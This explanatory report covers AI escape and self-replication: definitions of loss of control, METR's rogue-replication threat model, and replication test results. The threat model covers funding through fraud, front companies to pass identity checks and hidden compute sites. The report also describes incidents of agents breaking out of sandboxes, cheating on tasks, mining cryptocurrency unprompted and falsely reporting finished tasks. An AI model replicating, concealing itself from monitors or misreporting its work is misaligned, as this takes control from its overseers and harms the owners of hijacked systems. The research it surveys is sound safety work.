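# Escape and self-replication by AI systems: the risk and how law responds to it

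## What do "loss of control", "escape" and "self-replication" mean?

An AI system normally runs on computers that its developer owns or rents, and the developer can stop it at any time. An AI model escapes when it starts running on hardware that its developer does not control and cannot switch off. It self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. People fear that both could lead to loss of control, in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

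The fear is about as old as computing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that governments initiated at a summit in 2023, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. It reached the news in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test got into the systems of outside companies. This was not an escape in the sense just given, though much of the coverage called it one.

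### Weights, agents and sandboxes

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and a computer then uses them to calculate the model's answers from the text it is given. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. Some companies keep their weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish the weights, and no one can recall such an "open-weight" model once people have downloaded it.

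Copying weights is in one way like copying any other file, but size and hardware make it a different undertaking from copying an ordinary program. A classic computer worm is small enough to cross a network in seconds, and it runs on almost any machine with the right operating system. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Over a connection of one gigabit per second that takes more than two hours, even if nothing else uses the line. And the file does nothing by lying on a disk. To answer at a useful speed the model has to fit into the memory of specialised AI chips, each of which holds a few hundred gigabytes at most, so a model of this size needs several of them working together. (None of this protects against small models. Eight billion parameters at half a byte each come to four gigabytes, and a good laptop can run that.)

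A model by itself only turns input into output. The software around it lets it act on the world, and the combination is an agent. *AI escaped its sandbox what does that actually mean*, an explainer for people who do not write code, begins with the difference between a chatbot and an agent. The computer scientist Newport writes in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* that the talk of AI going rogue is about one specific kind of system, built around a fairly simple computer program. The program sends the model a description of the task, and the model returns text that names a next action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the description and asks the model again, repeating these steps until the task is done or someone stops it.

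An agent's actions can take place somewhere other than where its weights, the file of numbers that produces those actions, are stored. Most of the confusion about "escape" comes from overlooking this. For example, an agent can act on a computer in another country while its weights stay in the developer's data centre.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. Developers and outside testers use sandboxes to test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as attack a computer network, without letting it attack a real one.

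### The events that headlines merge

The OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, is typical of the headlines. An AI system generated the summary, and the OECD does not present the monitor's contents as its official view. The entry lumps together models from four companies, their exit from test environments, unauthorised activity on the open internet and a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others.

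In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, posted on 9 October 2026, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Sourbut warns that without these distinctions people will overreact to some events and dismiss others.

Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system, by technical means or by trickery. An AI agent that breaks in is doing what human criminals already do every day. Sourbut puts the worldwide damage from such crime at trillions of dollars a year but still calls the problem largely manageable, because defenders keep finding and fixing vulnerabilities. In a breakout, the agent gets past the limits of its own sandbox, while its weights stay on the developer's machines.

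In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, the running example in Sourbut's post, agents at OpenAI got out of an internal test environment and then into another company's network, but the model's weights stayed where they were. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) emphasizes that although the agents reached the public internet, the model kept running on OpenAI's own hardware, and someone could have cut the power to those machines as a last resort.

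In a full escape, the weights run somewhere else, so the developer, at least, no longer has that last resort. A model might cause this by copying its own weights out without permission, which is called self-exfiltration, but a human could also steal them. In October 2026, Sourbut classed both full escape and insider infiltration as hypothetical "but perhaps nearby".

Insider infiltration means that an AI system works against an organisation from a trusted position inside it, as a disloyal employee might. AI companies face a particular version of this risk because they use their own models internally, often before releasing them to the public. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* uses a related term, "rogue deployment", for copies of a model running without authorisation or oversight, and proposes to sort possible disasters by whether they involve one. Such copies can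 run outside the company or inside it. If they run inside, the company can still shut them down, but it first has to know that they exist.

In Loughborough University's *AI models 'escaping' test lab isn't evidence of rogue AI* (July 2026), a cyber security expert objected to the word "escape" because it implies that the machine wanted to get out. The expert argued that capability does not show intent, and that weak containment is no evidence of "an AI independently choosing to escape", since careless engineers and a system that followed its instructions would explain the event just as well. The warning about the word is sound, but it does not affect the distinctions above, which all depend on where the weights run and who can stop them. Bengio and colleagues similarly define the abilities that bear on loss of control purely by a system's observable outputs and effects, and assume nothing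 about consciousness or experience.

Self-replication is not confined to one of Sourbut's types. Bengio and colleagues describe it as copying code and model weights to new hardware, and their broader term, "autonomous replication and adaptation", covers altered variants as well as exact copies. A model that has sent its weights to a remote disk has exfiltrated itself, but it has not replicated until something runs them there. Replication also doesn't always require exfiltration. An open-weight model's weights are already public, so an agent built on it could replicate without any developer's security failing.

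An escape can also happen without a loss of control. If thieves steal a model and run it for their own purposes, it is out of its developer's reach and they may do great harm with it, but they still control it and could turn it off. Control can also be lost without an escape. Copies running unsupervised on a company's own machines might do irreparable damage even if the model's weights never leave the company's network.

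### What counts as loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which at least one general-purpose AI system operates "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This excludes a stolen system that the thieves control, and an ordinary malfunction that an engineer can fix quickly. The 2025 edition worded the definition slightly differently. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes it as requiring "no clear path to regaining control". The newer wording covers cases where the path is known but ruinous, such as shutting down a large part of the world's computing.

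According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require three conditions. AI systems would have to be capable enough to hide what they do from overseers, plan and act on their own, and evade attempts to regain control. They would also have to tend to use those capabilities harmfully, which is a separate condition because what a model can do when someone pushes it may differ greatly from what it tends to do unasked. Finally, people would have to deploy them where they have the opportunity to act this way. For example, an AI system with access to cloud computing accounts has opportunities to replicate itself that a customer service chatbot lacks.

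The propensity might come from a person who directs the system to undermine control. The more common concern is misalignment, meaning that the system pursues objectives its developers did not intend. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) distinguish misalignment from loss of control. They write that a system that robustly pursues what its developers intend will remain controllable, but developers may also keep control of a misaligned system if their safety measures are good enough.

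All this describes *active* loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that get around or oppose human oversight. In *passive* loss of control, people hand over one decision after another, because the systems are good at making them or because competitors are doing the same, until there are too many decisions, made too opaquely, for anyone to supervise. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information might reveal loss of control, describes this slower kind as something that can "accumulate through drift, dependency", and the displacement of people from the systems that run collective life. Some researchers think it is the more likely danger. But it doesn't require escape or self-replication and has different remedies, so what follows concerns the active kind.

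Even the active kind varies in degree. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, placed twelve scenarios from the literature on a graph and derived three grades from the result. The graph's axes are severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way.

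A grocery example, which is not Apollo's, illustrates these categories. An agent that orders stock for a supermarket buys four hundred crates of lettuce against instructions, and the manager cancels the order and revokes the agent's access. This is a *deviation*, which causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. If such agents handled ordering for most of a country's wholesalers, stopped responding to correction, and left shelves bare for weeks while firms rebuilt their systems by hand, that would be *bounded* loss of control, which causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, and Apollo's example is human extinction. In the grocery version, AI systems would control the supply of food, water and power, nobody could remove them, and humanity would die out under their control.

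The grades are useful for separating minor incidents from extinction, but they leave a gap. Uuk and colleagues summarise them as low severity with low persistence, high severity with low persistence, and high severity with high persistence. No grade covers low severity with high persistence, which would describe a self-replicating AI system that nobody can eradicate but that does little except use other people's computers. Under Bengio and colleagues' definition, such a system could well count as loss of control, since nobody controls it and removing it may be impossible. On Apollo's scale, it is too persistent to be a deviation and not severe enough for the higher grades. Stix and colleagues do say that their boundaries are not meant to be exact.

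### Whether anyone has defined "control"

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes the more basic criticism that writers on the subject seldom establish what control is before they discuss losing it, and so may be "trying to solve an undefined problem". It includes Apollo's paper in this criticism.

Chin and colleagues define control as "the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, and reliably achieve those ...". The definition is deliberately not about control *over* a machine. In their example, a farmer who has a splendid harvest but cannot cook will still go hungry, and what people care about in the end is the meal. To be in control, someone must be able to set and change goals; have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way; and have helpers whose goals fit the main goal well enough.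 On this definition, people can lose control through AI systems far below superhuman ability, and without any AI system gaining control of anything. Chin and colleagues add that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time.

Bengio and colleagues' definition does not answer the complaint, because it explains loss of control with the word "control". Apollo's grades measure how bad an event is and how long it lasts, which could also be measured for a burst dam. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Barrett and colleagues quote, does better in a passing reference to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". People can check whether they have each of those three abilities.

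Two papers address the complaint directly. Barrett and colleagues, writing half a year before Chin and colleagues, borrow an idea from the engineering of safety-critical systems. A controller keeps a system within set safety limits, and control is lost when the system moves outside them. Uuk and colleagues, writing a few months after Chin and colleagues, start from four types of control described by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in 2020. Under *explicit* control, a system follows orders to the letter, which is impossible with an order such as "Disobey me". Under *implicit* control, it applies common sense to orders. Under *intention-based* control, it works out what people probably want, and under *delegated* control, it acts on what it believes they would approve of, without waiting for a command. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as a failure of implicit or intention-based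 control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system's behaviour.

The word "predict" makes that definition very easy to meet. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers already cannot fully predict how a model will behave. If unreliable prediction is enough to count as loss of control, developers had lost some control before any agent left a sandbox.

The complaint therefore applies to the most prominent definition, but less to the field as a whole. It matters less for escape, where a rough notion of control is mostly enough and Chin and colleagues' loop supplies a good one. A developer has control in the relevant sense if they can see what a model is doing, decide to stop it and make it stop. A breakout mostly undermines the developer's ability to see what the model is doing. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues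 that AI companies moved quickly to tighten containment after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect loss of control lagged behind, and nobody can contain or control what they cannot see. An escape also removes the developer's means of stopping the model.

A law that uses the term "loss of control" needs a precise definition, because someone has to decide whether an event qualifies. California's Senate Bill 53, now in force, includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that AI developers must report. Stix and colleagues found that in American official usage the term can mean unauthorised access to personal data, or a car veering from the driver's intended path. Its meaning is unclear within AI too. *Signals in the Noise* quotes a policy practitioner who calls it "poorly defined to date". The study also notes that a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails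 is technically a case. If a law required companies to report loss of control without defining it, a cautious company would report every misbehaving chatbot, and the important reports would be hard to find. A less cautious company could claim that only an unrecoverable disaster qualifies, and report nothing while there was still time to act. Stix and colleagues worry about both false alarms and missed early warnings.

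A longer definition does not necessarily help. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, lists seven kinds of behaviour, as Stix and colleagues quote it. The first, that a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", would cover the lettuce order. Only the last mentions harm to humanity, and it is unclear whether that condition also applies to the other six.

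## Why would an escaped AI system be hard to stop, and how likely is an escape?

An escaped AI system, like a computer worm, would be hard to stop because there could be copies on many owners' machines and no single place to switch them all off. To get that far, a system would have to meet four conditions. It must be *capable* of leaving and running itself elsewhere. It must have the *propensity* to do so, or someone must direct it to. It must have an *opportunity*, such as access to its own weights. Its copies must then *survive and grow* while people try to remove them. The first three are roughly the conditions that Bengio and colleagues set for any loss of control. They treat survival as one of the capabilities, but this report lists it separately because it depends on the defenders as much as on the model.

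Because every link has to hold, modest disagreements about each one multiply into a much larger disagreement about the whole chain. To use invented numbers, someone who gives each of the four links an 80% chance, if the earlier ones hold, gets a 41% chance for the whole chain. Someone who gives each link 50% gets 6%, and someone who gives each link 20% gets less than 0.2%.

This arithmetic applies to a single attempt by one system. If a thousand agents each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of completing the chain, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 63%. The links also affect each other, since a more capable model is better at hiding a bad propensity and at finding opportunities nobody meant to give it.

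Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to measure a chain of this kind. They scored 13 models on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion, multiplied the three scores, and ran the models through 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure only if the agent completed a harmful objective and a second model, acting as monitor, missed it. The combined scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' average failure rates (1 would be a perfect match). Capability alone did not explain the differences. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally capable, but GPT-5.2 failed less often, and Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to monitoring evasion.

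The result supports the idea that the links multiply, but less strongly than the correlation suggests. Huang and colleagues built every scenario from one motive, one capability and one form of evasion, the same three factors that make up the score, so some agreement was to be expected. The correlation drops to 0.57 for individual scenarios. The score also only ranks models and does not give the probability that any of them will escape.

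### Which links people dispute

The dispute over capability has narrowed. RepliBench, a set of tests built by Black, Stickland and colleagues, divides the ability to replicate into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, setting up a copy on new hardware and persisting there for a long time. The models tested managed many of these components but posed no credible threat. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still found that agents failed reliably on longer tasks and could not dependably pass cloud computing companies' identity checks.

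Such findings go out of date quickly. According to Bengio and colleagues, the length of task an agent can complete doubles every seven months. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes Anthropic as saying that by June it was doubling about every four months. Over a year, tasks become 3.3 times as long at the slower rate and eight times as long at the faster one. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant who otherwise plays down the danger, said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that self-replication was now more than theoretical. It is still disputed whether models can self-replicate against well-defended systems and then persist.

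Whether AI systems are inclined to escape is much more contentious. The objection to the word "escape" also applies to "rogue", which Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls an unhelpful anthropomorphism. The computer scientist Vishal Misra says that the agents in the summer's incidents "did exactly what they were trained to do" (quoted in Ortutay, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Associated Press, 2026).

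Misra may well be right about the agents, but training can still produce the unwanted behaviour. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right without making the answers any better. Second, a model may draw the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

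METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* attributes this to training that rewards models for trying aggressively to solve problems, or to appear to have solved them. Such an agent could leave its developer's machines just because more computing power would help with its task, even if it had no wish for freedom. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technologies, describes a case like this in Ortutay's report. A system that bends the rules to reach its goal arranges to run on a cloud company's hardware, and whoever is paying may not know that it is there.

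There is some evidence that AI agents acquire resources without being asked. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which scientists linked with the Chinese company Alibaba said that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. There is much less evidence that agents tend to copy themselves out and keep running unprompted. In the experiment that prompted Live Science's article, the research group Palisade told the models to replicate. In the real world, the motive could also come from a person. Bengio and colleagues say some people may remove restrictions on AI systems out of malice, because they believe less human control over AI would be good, or because they are emotionally attached to the systems.

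People have the most direct control over opportunity, because they decide where to deploy a system. Bengio and colleagues emphasize the systems it works with, the resources it can reach and the actions it is authorized to take. A developer could limit all three. But restrictions take time and money and make agents less useful, so competition pushes developers to allow more. AI companies themselves give agents broad access to the computers used to develop and run models, where an escape would probably start.

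### Growth against removal

Suppose a hundred copies of an AI system have escaped. Whether that number grows or shrinks depends on how fast the copies multiply and how fast people remove them. The numbers in this example are invented.

Left alone, the copies double every 4 days. As a continuous rate, that is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 4, or about 17% a day. (Counted once a day, like interest, it comes to 19%.) If people remove copies at a continuous rate *r* and the growth rate is *g*, the number of copies after *t* days is

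N(t) = 100 × e^((g − r) × t)

| Removal rate | What the population does | Copies after 30 days | Copies after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Doubles every 4 days | About 18,000 | About 3.3 million |
| 10% a day | Doubles every 9.5 days | About 900 | About 8,100 |
| 20% a day | Halves every 26 days | About 45 | About 20 |

The population grows or shrinks by the difference between the copying rate and the removal rate. It still grows if defenders remove 10% of copies a day, but shrinks if they remove 20%. The break-even point is 17%, so to shrink the population, defenders must find and remove the average copy in less than about six days. Faster detection and removal therefore helps as much as an equal reduction in the copying rate. If better security stretched the natural doubling time to 8 days, the copying rate would fall below 9% a day, and removing 10% a day would be enough.

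Late detection makes an escape much harder to reverse. If nobody notices for the first 30 days, there are about 18,000 copies. Removal at 20% a day then takes about 195 days just to bring the number back to a hundred.

Real populations would not follow such smooth curves. Growth slows when suitable machines run out. Removal may suddenly speed up if one software update closes thousands of machines to the intruder, or slow down when only the best-hidden copies remain. Cleaned machines can also be reinfected if their owners don't fix the weakness that let the intruder in.

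### METR's account of rogue replication

In November 2024, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* at METR. It is the fullest early account of how AI agents outside human control might build up and maintain a large population, and it found no decisive barrier to their doing so.

The agents would need money to pay for computing power. The authors' main example of a source of income was a common type of email fraud, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payments. The authors estimated that agents with 5% of this criminal market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for one AI chip, $200 million would keep about 11,400 chips running all year. If each copy of the model needed eight chips, that would support about 1,400 copies, each able to work on many tasks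 at once.

Rogue agents would also need someone to sell them computing power. A rogue agent is not a legal person and cannot open an account in its own name, but the authors thought front companies could probably get past basic identity checks. They also pointed to consumer graphics cards, which they estimated made up about a tenth of the computing power available for running AI models.

Shutting the population down might fail because the copies could be spread across many places. The analysis considered a scattered network of small computing sites and concluded, based on conversations with specialists, that competent agents could probably hide most of them. If each group of copies handled its own money and security, finding one would not lead investigators to the others. Insurgent groups and criminal hacker networks organised this way have survived long and well-funded efforts to destroy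 them. In the example above, concealment would keep the removal rate low, and income would pay for growth.

Finding no decisive barrier does not show that the outcome is likely. The agents would have to be good at fraud, purchasing and concealment, and sustain all three for months. They would have to compete for the proceeds of fraud with human criminals, who can use the same models and already have bank accounts. A population that is hard to eradicate is also not necessarily a catastrophe. If it spent most of its income on its own computing bills, it might be a lasting and costly nuisance. Apollo's scale has no grade for this combination of high persistence and low severity. Taking over anything important would require much more capability, many more resources, or a position of trust that people had already given it.

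The hardware part of the analysis has changed most since 2024. METR's agents had to rent or buy chips. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic consider small models that would run on hijacked household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. Such a replicator would pay no rent and need no front company, though they expect it to be slow, with a doubling time of days. It would also have no central point to shut off.

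Researchers have moved from speculating about AI self-replication to testing it, at least on machines they deliberately made vulnerable. A more recent METR report, from May 2026, examined agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to a summary in besthub.dev's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR concluded that as of February and March 2026 these agents had the means, motive and opportunity for a "minimal rogue deployment". It also judged that such a deployment would probably fail if the company actively investigated or tried to shut it down. The company would have to notice it first, though, and according to the same summary, Anthropic's monitoring caught over 80% of cases in artificial scenarios, leaving up to a fifth uncaught.

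### Size, cost and criminals

Many security specialists remain unconvinced, mainly for practical reasons. The experts in Live Science's article say large models are hard to move unnoticed because sending hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. Watkins adds that self-replication is not currently feasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos because of the resources it would need.

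This objection is good where someone is monitoring the network, as a company with valuable weights should be. It applies less to smaller models and neglected networks. The model that copied itself in Palisade's experiment was about 119 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in 16 minutes. An open-weight model does not have to get past its developer's monitoring.

In Ortutay's report, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, agrees that things could get "really out of hand" if a model kept reappearing in places nobody could reach. But he calls this completely unrealistic, because the smartest current models need massive data centres that few places in the world could host. Zhou and Freeman's article, which appeared three weeks later, is partly a response to this objection, but it is mostly about models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, while Thickstun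 is talking about the most capable ones. By Zhou and Freeman's own account, these smaller models still make mistakes when they have to put all the steps together.

The two positions are compatible because, for now, there are few places where the models that would be most dangerous after an escape could run, and the models that could run almost anywhere are not very capable. This protection weakens as small models improve. It is also weaker than Thickstun suggests if large models can rent space in existing data centres, as in Aguirre's scenario. In that case, the scarcity of data centres matters less than whether cloud companies know who their customers are.

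Cost is a related obstacle. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, compares AI agents with an ordinary botnet, a network of hijacked devices under common control. A botnet costs its operators little to run, but AI agents need a model and the computing power to run it. If the model belongs to a company, the company can monitor the activity and cut it off. If the model is open-weight, the attackers have to pay for computing. "Either way it's a clear leash we've never had on a botnet", Lee says. Zhou and Freeman's scenario would remove both limits, since the model is freely available and other people's devices do the computing. But that scenario lies in the future, and Lee's description fits most of what attackers do with AI today.

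Other doubters think the worry should be about criminals who use AI, not AI that escapes. Watkins considers it more realistic in the near term that criminals will use AI agents to speed up familiar attacks. Begeek's *Des IA autonomes pourraient bientôt créer leurs propres botnets* (2026) cites specialists who say that AI mostly makes criminals' work easier and that traditional security remains the best protection. Sabin describes hackers who already use groups of agents to automate attacks. Anthropic has seen some malicious users switch to open models after running into the safeguards on Anthropic's models.

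The doubters are probably right about which problem is bigger today. But the two dangers overlap, because criminals can make an escape more likely by directing a model to replicate when it has no tendency to do so itself. A gang that released a self-replicating agent to earn money might later be unable to stop it, and arresting the gang would not remove the copies. The defences also overlap, since a hospital that fixes its software faster is safer from both criminals and runaway agents. Ortutay notes, however, that such fixes can take years at hospitals, schools and water systems.

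### What the forecasts say

In the most widely quoted forecast, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of agents could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" within six to twelve months (March to September 2027), potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (quoted in Sabin). That same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

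Security professionals objected at once, mostly to the words "entire internet". Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over so many separate networks and technologies would be nearly impossible, and that a more useful question is what "take over" means in practice. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that such forecasts leave out the steps from concept to reality. The forecast seems to rest on the attack on Hugging Face, but Sabin adds that the agents behind it were taking part in a hacking test with some of their safeguards switched off.

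Others in the industry think that agents could do great damage without controlling everything. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel told Sabin that they would only have to compromise a few widely used software suppliers. Something similar happened by accident in 2024, when one faulty update from a security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks, as Ortutay recalls. An escape could be hard to reverse even on a smaller scale. The objections to a takeover of the internet are strong, but they have little bearing on whether a few hundred copies of a model could survive somewhere on it.

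Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that a safety researcher at Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. This is one person's estimate. It covers every way AI might kill everyone, including ways that involve no escape, and excludes escapes that people contain or that do limited damage. It therefore can't be converted into a probability of escape. Neither can Amodei's forecast, which gives a date by which something could happen but no odds that it will.

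Bengio and colleagues give no probability of their own. They report that some experts find loss of control implausible, while others find it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe it could be. They trace the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Some doubters think AI will never develop the necessary capabilities, and others think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

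Each successful replication test weakens the first of these doubts but leaves the second almost unchanged, because a test on deliberately vulnerable machines measures copying, not detection. The second depends on how quickly real defenders notice and remove an intruder, and on whether future models become harder to catch. Goldstein quotes Anthropic's warning that today's rare cases of misalignment could compound as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood".

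## What have tests of self-replication found?

In 2023, AI agents failed all but the easiest tasks that self-replication would involve. By the middle of 2026, several had completed the whole process in laboratories, on machines that researchers had made easy to break into. Almost all of these agents were following instructions to replicate, so the results are much better evidence of what AI systems can do than of what they would do unasked.

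### The first evaluation and the "red line"

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from a 2023 evaluation by the team that later became METR. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues asked how close the models of the time were to "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning a model's ability to make money, buy computing power with it, install its own weights on new machines, and notice when a plan is failing and try another. They deliberately left out getting the weights away from the developer, because the weights might be stolen or leaked and they wanted a threshold that would still be useful if that happened.

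Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each of them 12 tasks. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one of the harder ones, an agent had to trick a student, who had agreed to play the victim, into giving up a university password, but it began by researching a different person with the same name. The researchers judged that the tasks the agents failed were considerably easier than replicating in the real world, and concluded that the agents were far from capable of it. They did not extend this conclusion to the next generation of models.

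Both models sometimes refused to do what the task required. A human overseer then replaced the refusal with a sentence in which the model agreed to make a plan, and let the model continue. The overseers did this ten times in the password run, for about 6% of the agent's actions. Kinniment and colleagues tested whether the agents could do the tasks, not whether they were inclined to, and most later studies have done the same.

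In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had crossed a "red line" by replicating themselves. International statements on AI safety commonly list self-replication among the few things AI should never do, and OpenAI and Google had recently suggested that their own models were far from being able to do it. Agents running on the Meta and Alibaba models produced a live, separate copy of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, respectively. The group later tested more systems and found that 11 out of 32 could replicate from start to finish, according to *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025).

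Few people dispute that the copying happened, but there is disagreement about how much it matters. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, point out that the Fudan group gave its agents direct access to the machine receiving the copy. Copying files to a computer one already controls and starting a program there is routine work for a system administrator. It is also only one item on Kinniment and colleagues' list, since the agents did not have to earn money, find hardware or get past anyone's security. Zhang and colleagues add that success at copying on request is a poor guide to risk, which also depends on an agent's surroundings and aims. If the red line is the bare ability to start a copy of oneself, the two models had crossed it, but a system with that ability could still be easy to switch off.

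### RepliBench and the missing pieces

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench in April 2025. It divides the four components of replication, from obtaining resources to persisting on new hardware, into 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 15 of the 20 families, and 9 of the 20 on their hardest variants.

AISI's *RepliBench* counts a model as having passed a family of tasks if it scored above 50% when it had ten attempts at each task and needed only one success. A model that succeeds in just 7% of independent attempts meets that standard, because its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. This measure is reasonable for steps that a rogue system could retry freely, but bad for steps where a single failure would alert somebody.

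The models were good at tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as ordering machines on cloud companies' websites and handling cryptocurrency payments. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at an identity check like those banks use. They also struggled to set up copies that would keep running and to get past the more realistic protections around model weights. AISI expected the identity check to become much easier, because image generators had improved since the test.

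The scores may understate what the models could do, because some failures probably had causes other than a lack of ability. Models sometimes reported finishing a task when they had taken no action, refused to continue after recognising that they were in a simulation, or skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious.

AISI tested each part separately. A model that cannot do all the parts probably cannot replicate on its own, so low scores are reassuring. High scores are weaker evidence of danger because, as AISI notes, a model may manage every part in isolation and still fail to combine them.

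According to Air and colleagues, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that success in its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI did not observe any model trying to self-replicate unprompted.

### Breaking in and copying in one run

Air and colleagues at Palisade tested whether an agent could complete every step of self-replication in a single run, a question RepliBench had left open. They told agents to break into a machine and install a working AI model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered a prompt. In some experiments, the copy then had to attack another machine.

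Only the open-weight models could copy themselves. The developers of Claude and GPT models keep the weights private, so agents running on those models installed one of Alibaba's Qwen models instead. Claude Opus 4.6's 81% result, the study's most quoted figure, therefore measures skill at breaking into a server and setting up another developer's model. Outside the laboratory, the same attack would have left a Qwen model running on a stranger's server, but Claude itself would not have escaped.

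The table gives Air and colleagues' results against the first target machine. The last column, calculated from their counts, includes the runs in which the model refused.

| Agent | Model it installed | Runs (refusals) | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen stand-in | 36 (0) | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Qwen stand-in | 43 (6) | 6 | 16% | 14% |
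| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Qwen stand-in | 40 (4) | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Qwen stand-in | 50 (3) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | Qwen stand-in | 127 (42) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | Qwen stand-in | 82 (46) | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 124 (77) | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 (11) | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues write that Qwen3.6-27B, a small model with 27 billion parameters, already matches GPT-5.4. This is true when refusals are excluded, though with 48 and 36 runs the real rates could easily differ by ten percentage points or more. When refusals are included, Qwen is well ahead. Excluding them is sensible in a test of ability, because the refusals were inconsistent and people can train an open-weight model not to refuse.

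The improvement across the Claude models came almost entirely from the second half of the job, the laborious work of getting a large model to run on an unfamiliar machine. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but left a working copy in only two. Claude Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 and left a working copy in 29. Because Claude Opus 4, the 2025 model, already broke in every time, the test could not measure any progress in hacking.

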